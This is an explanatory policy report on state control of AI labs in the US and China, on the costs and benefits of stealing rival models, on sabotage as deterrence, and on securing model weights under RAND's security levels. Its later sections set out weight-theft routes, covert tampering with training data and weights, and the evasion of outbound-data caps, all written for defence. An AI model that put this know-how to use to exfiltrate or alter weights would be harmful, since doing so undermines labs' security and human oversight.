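- Labs are automating their own research. jhallard accepts that a lab which depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives and a lot of AI is much easier to control, since governments know how to replace executives.

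The automation argument is the most important because it implies that the government gains by waiting, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". It also implies that the labs are weakening their own best defence against a takeover. How soon that matters depends on whether AI can replace the judgement of the best researchers, and jhallard says that even people inside the labs don't know whether it can.

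A takeover in the next year or two would give the government a strong model, a great deal of compute and perhaps a few months at the frontier. Security rules would shorten that time at the frontier, because the labs' many foreign researchers could not quickly get clearance for secret work.

### Nationalisation for defence and nationalisation for the public

People who call for nationalisation often want incompatible things. Aschenbrenner wants a secret national project because he expects AI to become a decisive weapon. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose turning the two companies into public bodies that produce open, transparent models. Institutions like the national laboratories would do the research, and regulated public utilities would run the data centres.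 They cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already have public AI labs.

A government worried about war would seize the labs when they looked too powerful, whereas Schneier and Sanders would have the government act if the labs failed commercially. In August they considered this likely because models lose their value within months and Chinese competitors give similar ones away. Buying a bankrupt company is legally simple and cheap, so their plan avoids most of the obstacles in *Youngstown* and the Fifth Amendment. But Anthropic's flotation three months later shows that investors did not share their pessimism, at least for the moment.

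Their plan has two weaknesses. If models are so expensive and lose value so quickly that no company can profit from them, taxpayers would take on the same costs. The plan would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone unhappy with that leave, which would speed up the loss of staff that jhallard describes. They can accept this loss more easily than Aschenbrenner could, because they want useful public models and have no interest in a race to AGI.

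Spencer Ackerman has the same democratic aims as they do, but he wants expropriation without waiting for a collapse. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government would have to pay for the shares it took unless they had already become worthless.

Which of these camps wins the argument could affect China's access to the best American models. A military project would classify the models' weights, while a public utility of the kind Schneier and Sanders propose might publish them, and China could then download them.

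### How China controls labs it does not own

The Chinese government could take over a lab much more easily than the American government could. The Cairo Review argues that this same power makes a takeover largely unnecessary, because the government can already steer private companies in many ways. The government also has reasons to hold back, since China's labs compete fiercely with one another and depend on young engineers who want freedom to experiment. A lab that answered mainly to officials could lose its best people and slow down. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed the government's support for private companies.

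Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members organise at work, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever there are at least three members. In a private firm, the branch has no vote on the board, and its influence varies and is hard to see from outside. The state can get a vote by buying shares, as it did in 2021, when a state-owned entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. This gave the Chinese state a more direct say in the company than the US government got from its 9.9% stake in Intel.

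The Chinese state can also influence labs by funding them. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and city governments also invest in labs. Compute may matter more than money, because Chinese labs are so short of it. The government is pushing state-owned companies to build large computing centres, according to the Cairo Review, and its new five-year plan covers leasing that capacity and evaluating models. A lab that depends on a state-owned data centre for training will find it hard to ignore official advice.

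Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a lab would have little legal basis for refusing a request from the security services. Article 8 requires those services to respect people's lawful rights, but a company would struggle to enforce this against them. These laws do not prove that the state has demanded anything from a particular lab.

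The evidence for travel limits is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and no published rule bans AI staff in general from travelling. If the reports are right, China is directly restricting the movement of skilled people, the asset that is hardest for a government to keep.

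The Chinese government can also block the sale of technology abroad. In August 2020, when the US government was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed a licence to include its algorithm in a sale. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

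According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might consider formal nationalisation if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a major security or political incident, or in a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, the Review predicts that officials would first try tighter licences, more Party involvement and direct instructions.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces and letting defence research benefit the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and became head of a new commission to oversee it in 2017. It works mostly through ordinary-looking channels. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes tenders that private companies can bid for, and universities with close military ties do joint research with civilian firms.

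The policy does not mean that every Chinese lab works for the army. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in military work. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the NSA to assist with cyber operations against China. A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. This remains an allegation because the official was unnamed and there is little public evidence for it.

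There is much stronger evidence that the PLA uses Chinese models. Reuters has found DeepSeek mentioned in many PLA procurement documents. These mentions do not show that the company took part, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a military unit can download and adapt a model without asking. Open release therefore achieves much of what military-civil fusion is meant to achieve, whether or not the lab wants to cooperate.

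### The two systems compared

American labs work more closely with their country's intelligence services than Chinese labs are known to, but they are also freer to refuse. A Chinese lab that publicly refused the PLA would have no realistic prospect of winning an injunction like the one Anthropic won, because China's courts are subordinate to the Party.

That difference probably matters more than who owns the shares. The US government can still lose in court even though it has taken stakes in more than 40 companies, while the Chinese government can direct a lab without owning any of it. The gap narrowed in 2026, because the order against Fable 5 was abrupt and barely explained, like the Chinese instructions that American officials criticise.

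The Cairo Review warns that China may steer its labs so heavily that they stop innovating, while the United States may leave its labs alone until a crisis and then improvise. It also warns that each government interprets the other's controls as preparation for war. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that the US government will not let a company's values constrain it, and many American analysts already regard Chinese labs as state property. If officials in either country act on these interpretations, they will have a reason to tighten control of their own labs, and the other side will see that as confirming its suspicions.

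## When a government gains by stealing a rival's AI

A government that takes over its own labs gets only what those labs have. If a foreign lab is ahead, the government has four options:

- It can build, by giving its own labs more money and chips. This is slow, but the country ends up with people who know how to make the next model.
- It can steal the rival's model weights or algorithmic secrets.
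- It can sabotage the rival's project. This slows the leader down but gives the saboteur no new capability.
- It can negotiate limits for both sides, which will probably hold only if each can check on the other.

Governments often combine development, theft and negotiation. In 1946, the Soviet Union was building an atomic bomb using stolen American designs while discussing international control of atomic energy at the United Nations.

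### When theft pays

A simple formula gives the expected gain from theft:

expected gain = (p × m × v) − c − r

Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds, m is the number of months it saves, v is the value of each month and c is the cost of the operation. The last term, r, is the expected retaliation, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the damage the victim would then do.

The numbers in this example are invented. A country whose labs are seven months behind tries to steal the leader's newest model, with a 40% chance of success. It would need a month to get the model running, so success would save six months, each worth $5 billion. The operation costs $0.5 billion. The thief has a 50% chance of being caught, in which case the victim would impose sanctions that cost it $10 billion, so r, the expected cost of retaliation, is $5 billion. The expected gain is 0.4 × 6 ×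 5 − 0.5 − 5, or $6.5 billion.

Modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If better security cuts the chance of success to 15%, the country should expect to lose $1 billion. If the country trails by only three months, so that theft saves it two months, it should expect to lose $1.5 billion.

The example is also too generous to the thief, because it values all six months equally. Labs in both countries keep improving their own models after the theft. If they improve at the same pace, the thief's advantage shrinks like this:

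| Months since the theft | Stolen model's lead over the thief's own best | Stolen model's distance behind the frontier | Value that month (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 1 month | $5 billion |
| 4 | 3 months | 4 months | $2.5 billion |
| 7 | none | 7 months | nothing |

If the value falls steadily in this way, the six months are worth $15 billion instead of $30 billion, and the expected gain drops from $6.5 billion to $0.5 billion.

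A government can gain more from theft if it also takes algorithmic secrets or uses the stolen model to speed up its own research, and will gain less if it has few chips. The largest uncertainty is v. If AI starts to accelerate AI research as much as Aschenbrenner expects, a month could be worth so much that a government would accept terrible odds and severe sanctions. At today's pace, the expected gains and costs of theft are much closer to equal. A potential victim can make theft less worthwhile through better security, which lowers p, limits on chip sales, which lower v, and credible threats, which raise r.

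### How much time atomic espionage saved

The Soviet atomic bomb is the usual evidence that a government gains by stealing a strategic technology. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the Manhattan Project's British team, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was more or less a copy of it.

Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project range from 18 months to about three years. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put it at 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on a book by the historian David Holloway, says that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage.

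Much of the saving came from avoiding dead ends. The United States had built three plants to enrich uranium, each with a different process, and Fuchs had worked on the process that proved far better than the others. He also reported a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have found, since they had no plutonium to test. The equivalent in AI would be a list of the training methods that a lab tried and abandoned, which would be especially useful to a country short of compute.

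The spies' reports were useful because Soviet physicists were already good. By 1941, two of these physicists had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). But the Soviet government did not always trust what it stole. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. A government that steals model weights would have a similar worry, because it cannot easily tell whether someone has trained hidden behaviour into them.

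Espionage did not solve the Soviet bomb project's shortage of materials. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States and its partners had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, and shortages of uranium and heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. By 1951, the project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had first promised a bomb for 1947. He reportedly said that the discovery of 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If uranium was the main bottleneck, the lower estimates of how much time the spies saved are more plausible. A shortage of chips may similarly limit a government that steals AI models.

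The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was close to a controlled experiment on the value of stolen designs. In 1948, Fuchs gave the Soviets American design ideas from 1946. One Soviet team received them, and another, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in 1953, used Sakharov's idea. The stolen concept proved unworkable, as American physicists had also discovered.

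The theft and the Soviet test also provoked a reaction from the United States. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue four days after Fuchs signed his confession in January 1950. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it is unclear whether the case affected that order, but it definitely influenced a second one. The loss of the American monopoly also helped prompt NSC 68, a government report that called for massive military spending. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that the Soviets had kept their test secret in the hope of avoiding exactly this response.

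Each month the theft saved was probably worth less to Soviet security than it seemed at the time, although Stalin had no way of knowing that. The United States had only 56 atomic bombs in 1948, by Carnegie Quarterly's count, and it did not use its monopoly to attack.

### What copying computers cost

The Soviet Union did worse with computers, where the technology kept changing. In the late 1960s, it decided to build a family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists objected and wanted to develop one of their own designs. Engineers worked from an IBM machine smuggled in through Poland.

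The Soviet Union had good reasons to adopt an IBM-compatible standard. Its ministries had been building machines that could not run one another's programs, and the standard gave them access to a large stock of existing software. The Soviet Union and its allies eventually made more than 15,000 IBM-compatible computers.

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 and its successor, the System/370, in 1970. The first Soviet copies of the 360 arrived only in the early 1970s, when the original was out of date, and Soviet engineers then began copying a 370. A country that copies only finished products will always be late. The copies were also hard to sell outside the Soviet bloc, partly because the chipmakers had rounded the pin spacing from 2.54 millimetres to 2.5.

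Copying took engineers and money away from Soviet designs. The best known of these, the BESM-6, went into production in 1968, and the factory was still making it in the 1980s. It must have been a good machine, but it should have had a successor long before. Disorganised ministries and poor chipmaking also contributed to the Soviet lag, but copying made it harder to catch up. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that Soviet acquisitions in general often ended in technical dead ends.

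East Germany did better. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used reports from East German informants in the West from 1970 to 1989 to measure the economic return on spying. They estimate that without industrial espionage, East Germany's total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the gain came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and it was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. But espionage also crowded out East Germany's own research, as The Diplomat notes.

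China's AI labs resemble the East German industries that gained most from espionage. They are only months behind and have excellent engineers, so they could absorb stolen secrets quickly. The Soviet computer industry is a warning about what could happen if Chinese labs came to rely on theft, though at present they do a great deal of original work.

### American spying and China's accusations

The United States also breaks into foreign technology companies. In March 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had got into servers at the Shenzhen headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Their reports drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In the operation, called Shotgiant, the NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese army and to spy on other countries through the equipment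 they bought from Huawei. According to Der Spiegel, the NSA also copied the source code of some Huawei products.

The NSA said in its defence that it does not pass what it collects to American companies. The US government has long considered spying for national security normal and stealing for the benefit of companies illegitimate. President Obama put this distinction into a directive in January 2014, and President Biden kept it in a 2022 order. Both allow American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets if the purpose is to protect national security.

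China accuses the United States of much the same conduct that others accuse it of. In September 2022, Chinese investigators said the NSA had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In December 2024, China's cybersecurity response centre accused US intelligence of stealing trade secrets from two unnamed Chinese technology organisations. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years trying to penetrate the centre that keeps China's official time. Outsiders have not been able to confirm most of this, but the Huawei documents make it plausible that the NSA runs such operations.

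The American distinction is much harder to apply to AI than to a machine tool or a seed, because the same model can run a call centre and look for flaws in a rival's military networks. An American agency that copied the weights of an unreleased Chinese model could say it was assessing a threat. A Chinese agency that copied Claude could say the same, and military-civil fusion would make it difficult to keep the model away from companies. The distinction also suits a country that is ahead, since its companies have less to gain from stolen technology.

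As long as the United States leads, stealing Chinese weights would save it little or no time. It has more reason to spy on Chinese labs to learn how far behind they are and what they plan to build. This information is valuable because a government that overestimates its rival may rush unnecessarily, but the formula leaves that value out.

### The undertaking of 2015

In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The United States had been preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, and this probably helped persuade Xi. The commitment did not cover ordinary espionage and included no system for checking compliance.

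In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported far fewer successful break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked than three years earlier. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the undertaking. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American exposure of the hackers. Some of the remaining groups may have become better at hiding.

By 2018, the US government had publicly accused China of breaking its word, and that year American prosecutors charged hackers they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations, as it denies commercial hacking in general, and said it was a major victim of cyberattacks. The timing suggests that the threat of sanctions may have restrained China for a while, and that the effect faded as relations worsened.

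The agreement would do little to protect an AI lab even if both sides kept it. It forbids only theft meant to help companies, so a government that stole a model for its army or intelligence service could claim to have complied.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A government that cannot catch up in AI and fears what the leader will do may prefer to sabotage the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

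Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that one state's superintelligence project endangers the others whether or not that state keeps control of its AI. If it loses control, the AI could harm everyone. If it keeps control, it might use the AI to dominate its rivals, for example by locating their nuclear submarines. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and if every state understands this, none will try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

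The attacks they describe become steadily more severe:

1. Spies read a lab's messages and get into its employees' devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training data, tamper with the weights or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the same targets.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

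The theft of model weights is on the second step, alongside covert sabotage. This grouping is sensible because a hacker who can copy a lab's weights can often alter them too. A lab that discovers an intruder may not know whether the intruder came to copy the weights or to alter them.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against an AI Manhattan Project because they think no state could reliably protect it. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground, building one underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders would be a danger in either case. They add that satellites would spot the site, many of the project's best researchers would be Chinese citizens, and China would respond before the project was finished.

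The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, perhaps at a nuclear power, because of what it thinks a training run will produce. The paper's own precedents are discouraging. It cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States' consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both rivals got the bomb. States have carried out such attacks mainly on weaker opponents, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010.

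Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that a state would rarely need bombs. Training runs are unpredictable, so a lab might blame a sabotaged run on bad luck, and the attacker would risk little retaliation. But an attack that nobody notices doesn't deter anyone. The leader would lose some months and try again. To deter the leader, the attacker has to make it known that it is willing to sabotage runs, and then the leader will suspect the attacker whenever a run fails.

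Governments would also struggle to know when to act. A missile launch is visible, but the discovery that lets AI take over AI research might be a few pages of code, and the data centre that runs it might look like one serving ordinary customers. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies is easy, requiring only an unknown flaw in the phones or chat software their staff use. They also want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In time, an AI system could carry out these inspections on site and report only whether the project had kept to the rules.

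Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges, and a lab can keep copies of its weights in several places. Delay may be enough if the attacker can repeat it, but the victim learns from each attack how to defend itself. Each attack also gives the victim's government a reason to take over the lab and hide its work, which would make the next attack harder to judge. The paper proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

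A frightened government could realistically turn to covert sabotage, and a leader would be unwise to ignore that option. The claim that sabotage already produces a stable stand-off is much less convincing, because the stability depends on inspections, agreed limits and clear warnings that governments have not yet negotiated.

### What an agreement would need

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and could not check. A workable agreement would therefore need a way to check compliance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor large training runs, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. It would begin by testing frontier models and later audit data centres as well. Countries that rejected its safeguards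 could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks inspectors could manage to watch the training sites, because only a few companies can afford frontier training and the sites they need are huge and visible.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason for doubt. Washington and Moscow held no substantive talks about the bomb between the bombing of Hiroshima and the start of UN negotiations in June 1946. Holloway once sympathised with the physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted to approach Stalin early and treat the bomb as a common threat. Holloway now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, though an early approach might have left less bitterness.

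Belfield's plan at least offers the country that is behind something it needs. But Beijing has been reluctant to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which suggests that a government determined to make its own chips will not give up much for access to foreign ones.

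## How model weights are protected from state hackers

Unless governments agree on limits, a frontier lab has to rely mostly on its own security to protect its model weights from foreign spies. Good security lowers p, the chance that a theft succeeds. Security is usually measured on the five-level scale that RAND introduced in 2024.

### RAND's scale

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and the AI labs. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each class as the protection a lab needs to stop it.

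| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Tightly restricted access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
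| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that of top secret material, eight layers |

The same intelligence agency can belong to both of the top two classes. SL4 is meant to stop operations that a leading agency can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 is meant to stop the few that get its best people and almost unlimited money. A lab therefore needs SL5 if a powerful government wants its model badly enough. RAND says only that a lab at SL5 could "plausibly" claim to stop most of these operations.

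The number of layers of defence needed rises quickly against state hackers because they know of flaws that nobody else has found, so any single layer may fail. If each layer stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through one attack in four, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent, which they are not if one administrator's login opens all eight.

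### How attackers could reach the weights

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Most involve remote intrusion, insiders, physical access or suppliers.

Remote intruders exploit flaws in software, steal employees' logins, or look for a copy of the weights in a less protected place. The flaw can be outside the lab's own servers. Hackers broke into the password manager LastPass through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Labs defend themselves by updating software quickly, requiring physical security keys to log in, and keeping the weights in as few places as possible.

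An intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and American prosecutors have charged people with taking AI secrets for China. A lab can give fewer people access, require two people to approve sensitive actions, and let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

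Physical attacks range from planting a small device in a data centre to an armed break-in. Besides guards and searches, a promising defence is confidential computing. Chips protect the weights even during use, so that someone who controls the machine cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

Attackers can also reach a lab through its suppliers. In October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's account on Slack, an office chat service, through weaknesses at other companies. Chat messages can contain algorithmic secrets and show an attacker who has access to what, though they don't include the weights themselves. At SL3, a lab has to check its whole supply chain, including the makers of its air conditioners.

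A lab has to cover all of these routes, because excellent software security does not help against a bribed engineer. None of these defences prevents distillation, which does not require a break-in.

RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance. These estimates assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights. So the chance of stealing the weights from a lab near SL3 should be much lower.

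The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a victim may not notice. Officials also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Why labs limit outbound traffic

Weights are very large files, which gives defenders an advantage. The time a thief needs to send them out over a network is their size divided by the connection speed.

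A lab can slow the theft of model weights by capping outbound traffic from its data centre. A model of one trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to transfer out at 10 megabytes a second. If the lab capped traffic at 0.1 megabytes a second, the transfer would take about 116 days. At the same cap, Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would take about 324 days.

The lab then has months to notice the theft, and the delay makes the stolen model less valuable. If a country's labs are seven months behind, more than half of that time would pass before it had a complete copy.

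The limit on outgoing data has to be built into the hardware so that it still works when hackers control the software. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of detailed requirements, relies on such a limit because it holds even if nobody detects the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. A thief can shrink the weights first, for example by storing each one in half a byte, which halves the time needed to extract them but makes the model somewhat worse. The lab therefore needs to leave a margin for this when it sets the limit.

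But data also has to leave to reach customers. A service that sends text to a million people at once, at 20 bytes a second each (roughly reading speed), needs 20 megabytes a second of outbound capacity. A thief who could use all of that capacity could extract the terabyte in 14 hours.

The lab can reduce this conflict by putting systems that exchange a lot of data inside the protected area, so that only the final results leave. It can also compress the outgoing text, which shrinks much more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having a weaker model outside the protected area put questions to the most capable model, which sends back only very short answers. The weaker model then writes the full text for the customer.

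RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, both could be right in different settings. A tight cap suits an unreleased model that a few hundred researchers use, but is much harder to apply to a product with millions of customers.

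A cap does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and it does very little to protect algorithmic secrets. A one-megabyte document describing a new training method would pass through a limit of 0.1 megabytes per second in ten seconds. Descriptions of the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping secret in December 2026 are probably also small enough to get through. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate five-level scale for algorithmic secrets and points out that an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

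### How well OpenAI and Anthropic were protected in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*).

Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the assessments on the record. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is far below what they would need to stop China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

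RAND offers its security levels as guidelines that anyone can use to judge a lab, so a rating on the scale is not a certificate from RAND. RAND's own experts disagreed on the details of SL3, so assessors may reach different conclusions from the same facts.

Anthropic did not dispute the rating in its reported response. It said stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither response shows that the company is above SL3.

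The best evidence for the report comes from Anthropic, which had little reason to make its own security look worse than it was. In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. That risk report covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SL3 is meant to stop insiders but not government hackers, so the admission fits a rating slightly below SL3.

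*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard for preventing the misuse and theft of its models. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is separate from SL3, so a lab that meets ASL-3 has not necessarily reached SL3.

Anthropic's security has probably improved since the summer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. He said no security incident prompted the delay. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, started replacing outside software with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that AI tools were finding flaws on this scale across the industry.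 If so, the number reflects the tools more than Anthropic's security. But a foreign intelligence service with similar tools could have found some of the same flaws first.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 specific controls and estimates that a lab can put all of them in place within six to 12 months. These controls would protect a lab against criminals and most disloyal employees, but probably not against China's best hackers. Some experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

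### What SL4 and SL5 would cost in research speed

At SL4, a lab stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It has to build important protections into the hardware, which may mean redesigning its data centres. It also audits the code on staff devices, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and lets the security team refuse other teams' requests.

SL5 requires the lab to keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when a model is serving customers. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because nobody had developed the specialised hardware needed to serve customers safely. Some steps are slow however much a lab spends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

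These measures slow everyday research. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Everyone else would have to work through an interface that permits only approved operations, and a researcher with an unusual idea might have to wait for someone to extend the interface. Engineers could no longer download outside code and try it the same afternoon. At SL5, if a fault stopped the isolated system, staff could not plug in an outside device to diagnose it, even if customers were waiting.

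According to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has said that stopping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures, which a company probably could not adopt any time soon while still developing AI quickly. He was defending Anthropic's decision to weaken its safety commitments earlier in 2026, so the argument suited the company. But Rosen, who criticises the labs, agrees that the necessary restrictions could slow them down.

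Anthropic's six-week delay gives a rough idea of when a delay to prevent theft is worthwhile. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so if a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the country benefits when the delay lowers the chance of theft by more than about 20 percentage points. OpenAI and Google keep working while Anthropic waits, so the country loses much less time than Anthropic does, and the true threshold is probably lower.

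AI may eventually make security cheaper, since Claude is already helping Anthropic write secure replacements for outside software. But AI also helps attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo expects AI models to strengthen even those with few resources, so a lab that leaves its defences unchanged will probably become less secure.

### Why labs spend too little on security

A lab pays the whole cost of protecting its weights but gets only part of the benefit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that a theft can hurt both the developer's business and its country's competitiveness. The lab has a commercial reason to prevent only the harm to its business.

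In an example with invented numbers, a set of security measures costs a lab $3 billion, mostly in delayed sales, and lowers the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. A theft would cost the lab $5 billion and the rest of the country $30 billion. The measures save the lab 0.2 × 5, or $1 billion on average, so it will not adopt them. They save the country as a whole, including the lab, 0.2 × 35, or $7 billion, so the country is better off if the lab adopts them.

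The lab itself may well lose little if an intelligence service runs its stolen model in secret, because this takes no customers away. A theft that became public would be far more expensive. At Anthropic's valuation of almost $2 trillion, a 2% fall in the share price would cost its owners about $40 billion. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to avoid a public scandal, but a theft that nobody discovers wouldn't lower its share price.

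Competition makes model weights harder to protect. If three American labs have models of similar quality, a thief needs only one and will choose the easiest target. A lab that moves to SL4 alone loses research time, and the country gains little because the thief can steal from another lab. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry while promising less for itself. This position, though it looks hypocritical, makes sense for a company that would accept the delay if its rivals had to accept it too.

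### The case for government help

A legal standard for all frontier labs would solve much of this problem. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules and found that a working system needs a capable authority, clear requirements, checks on compliance and penalties. RAND's controls could serve as the requirements. The White House accord of September 2026 lets the labs choose the auditors who check compliance, and it has no legal penalties.

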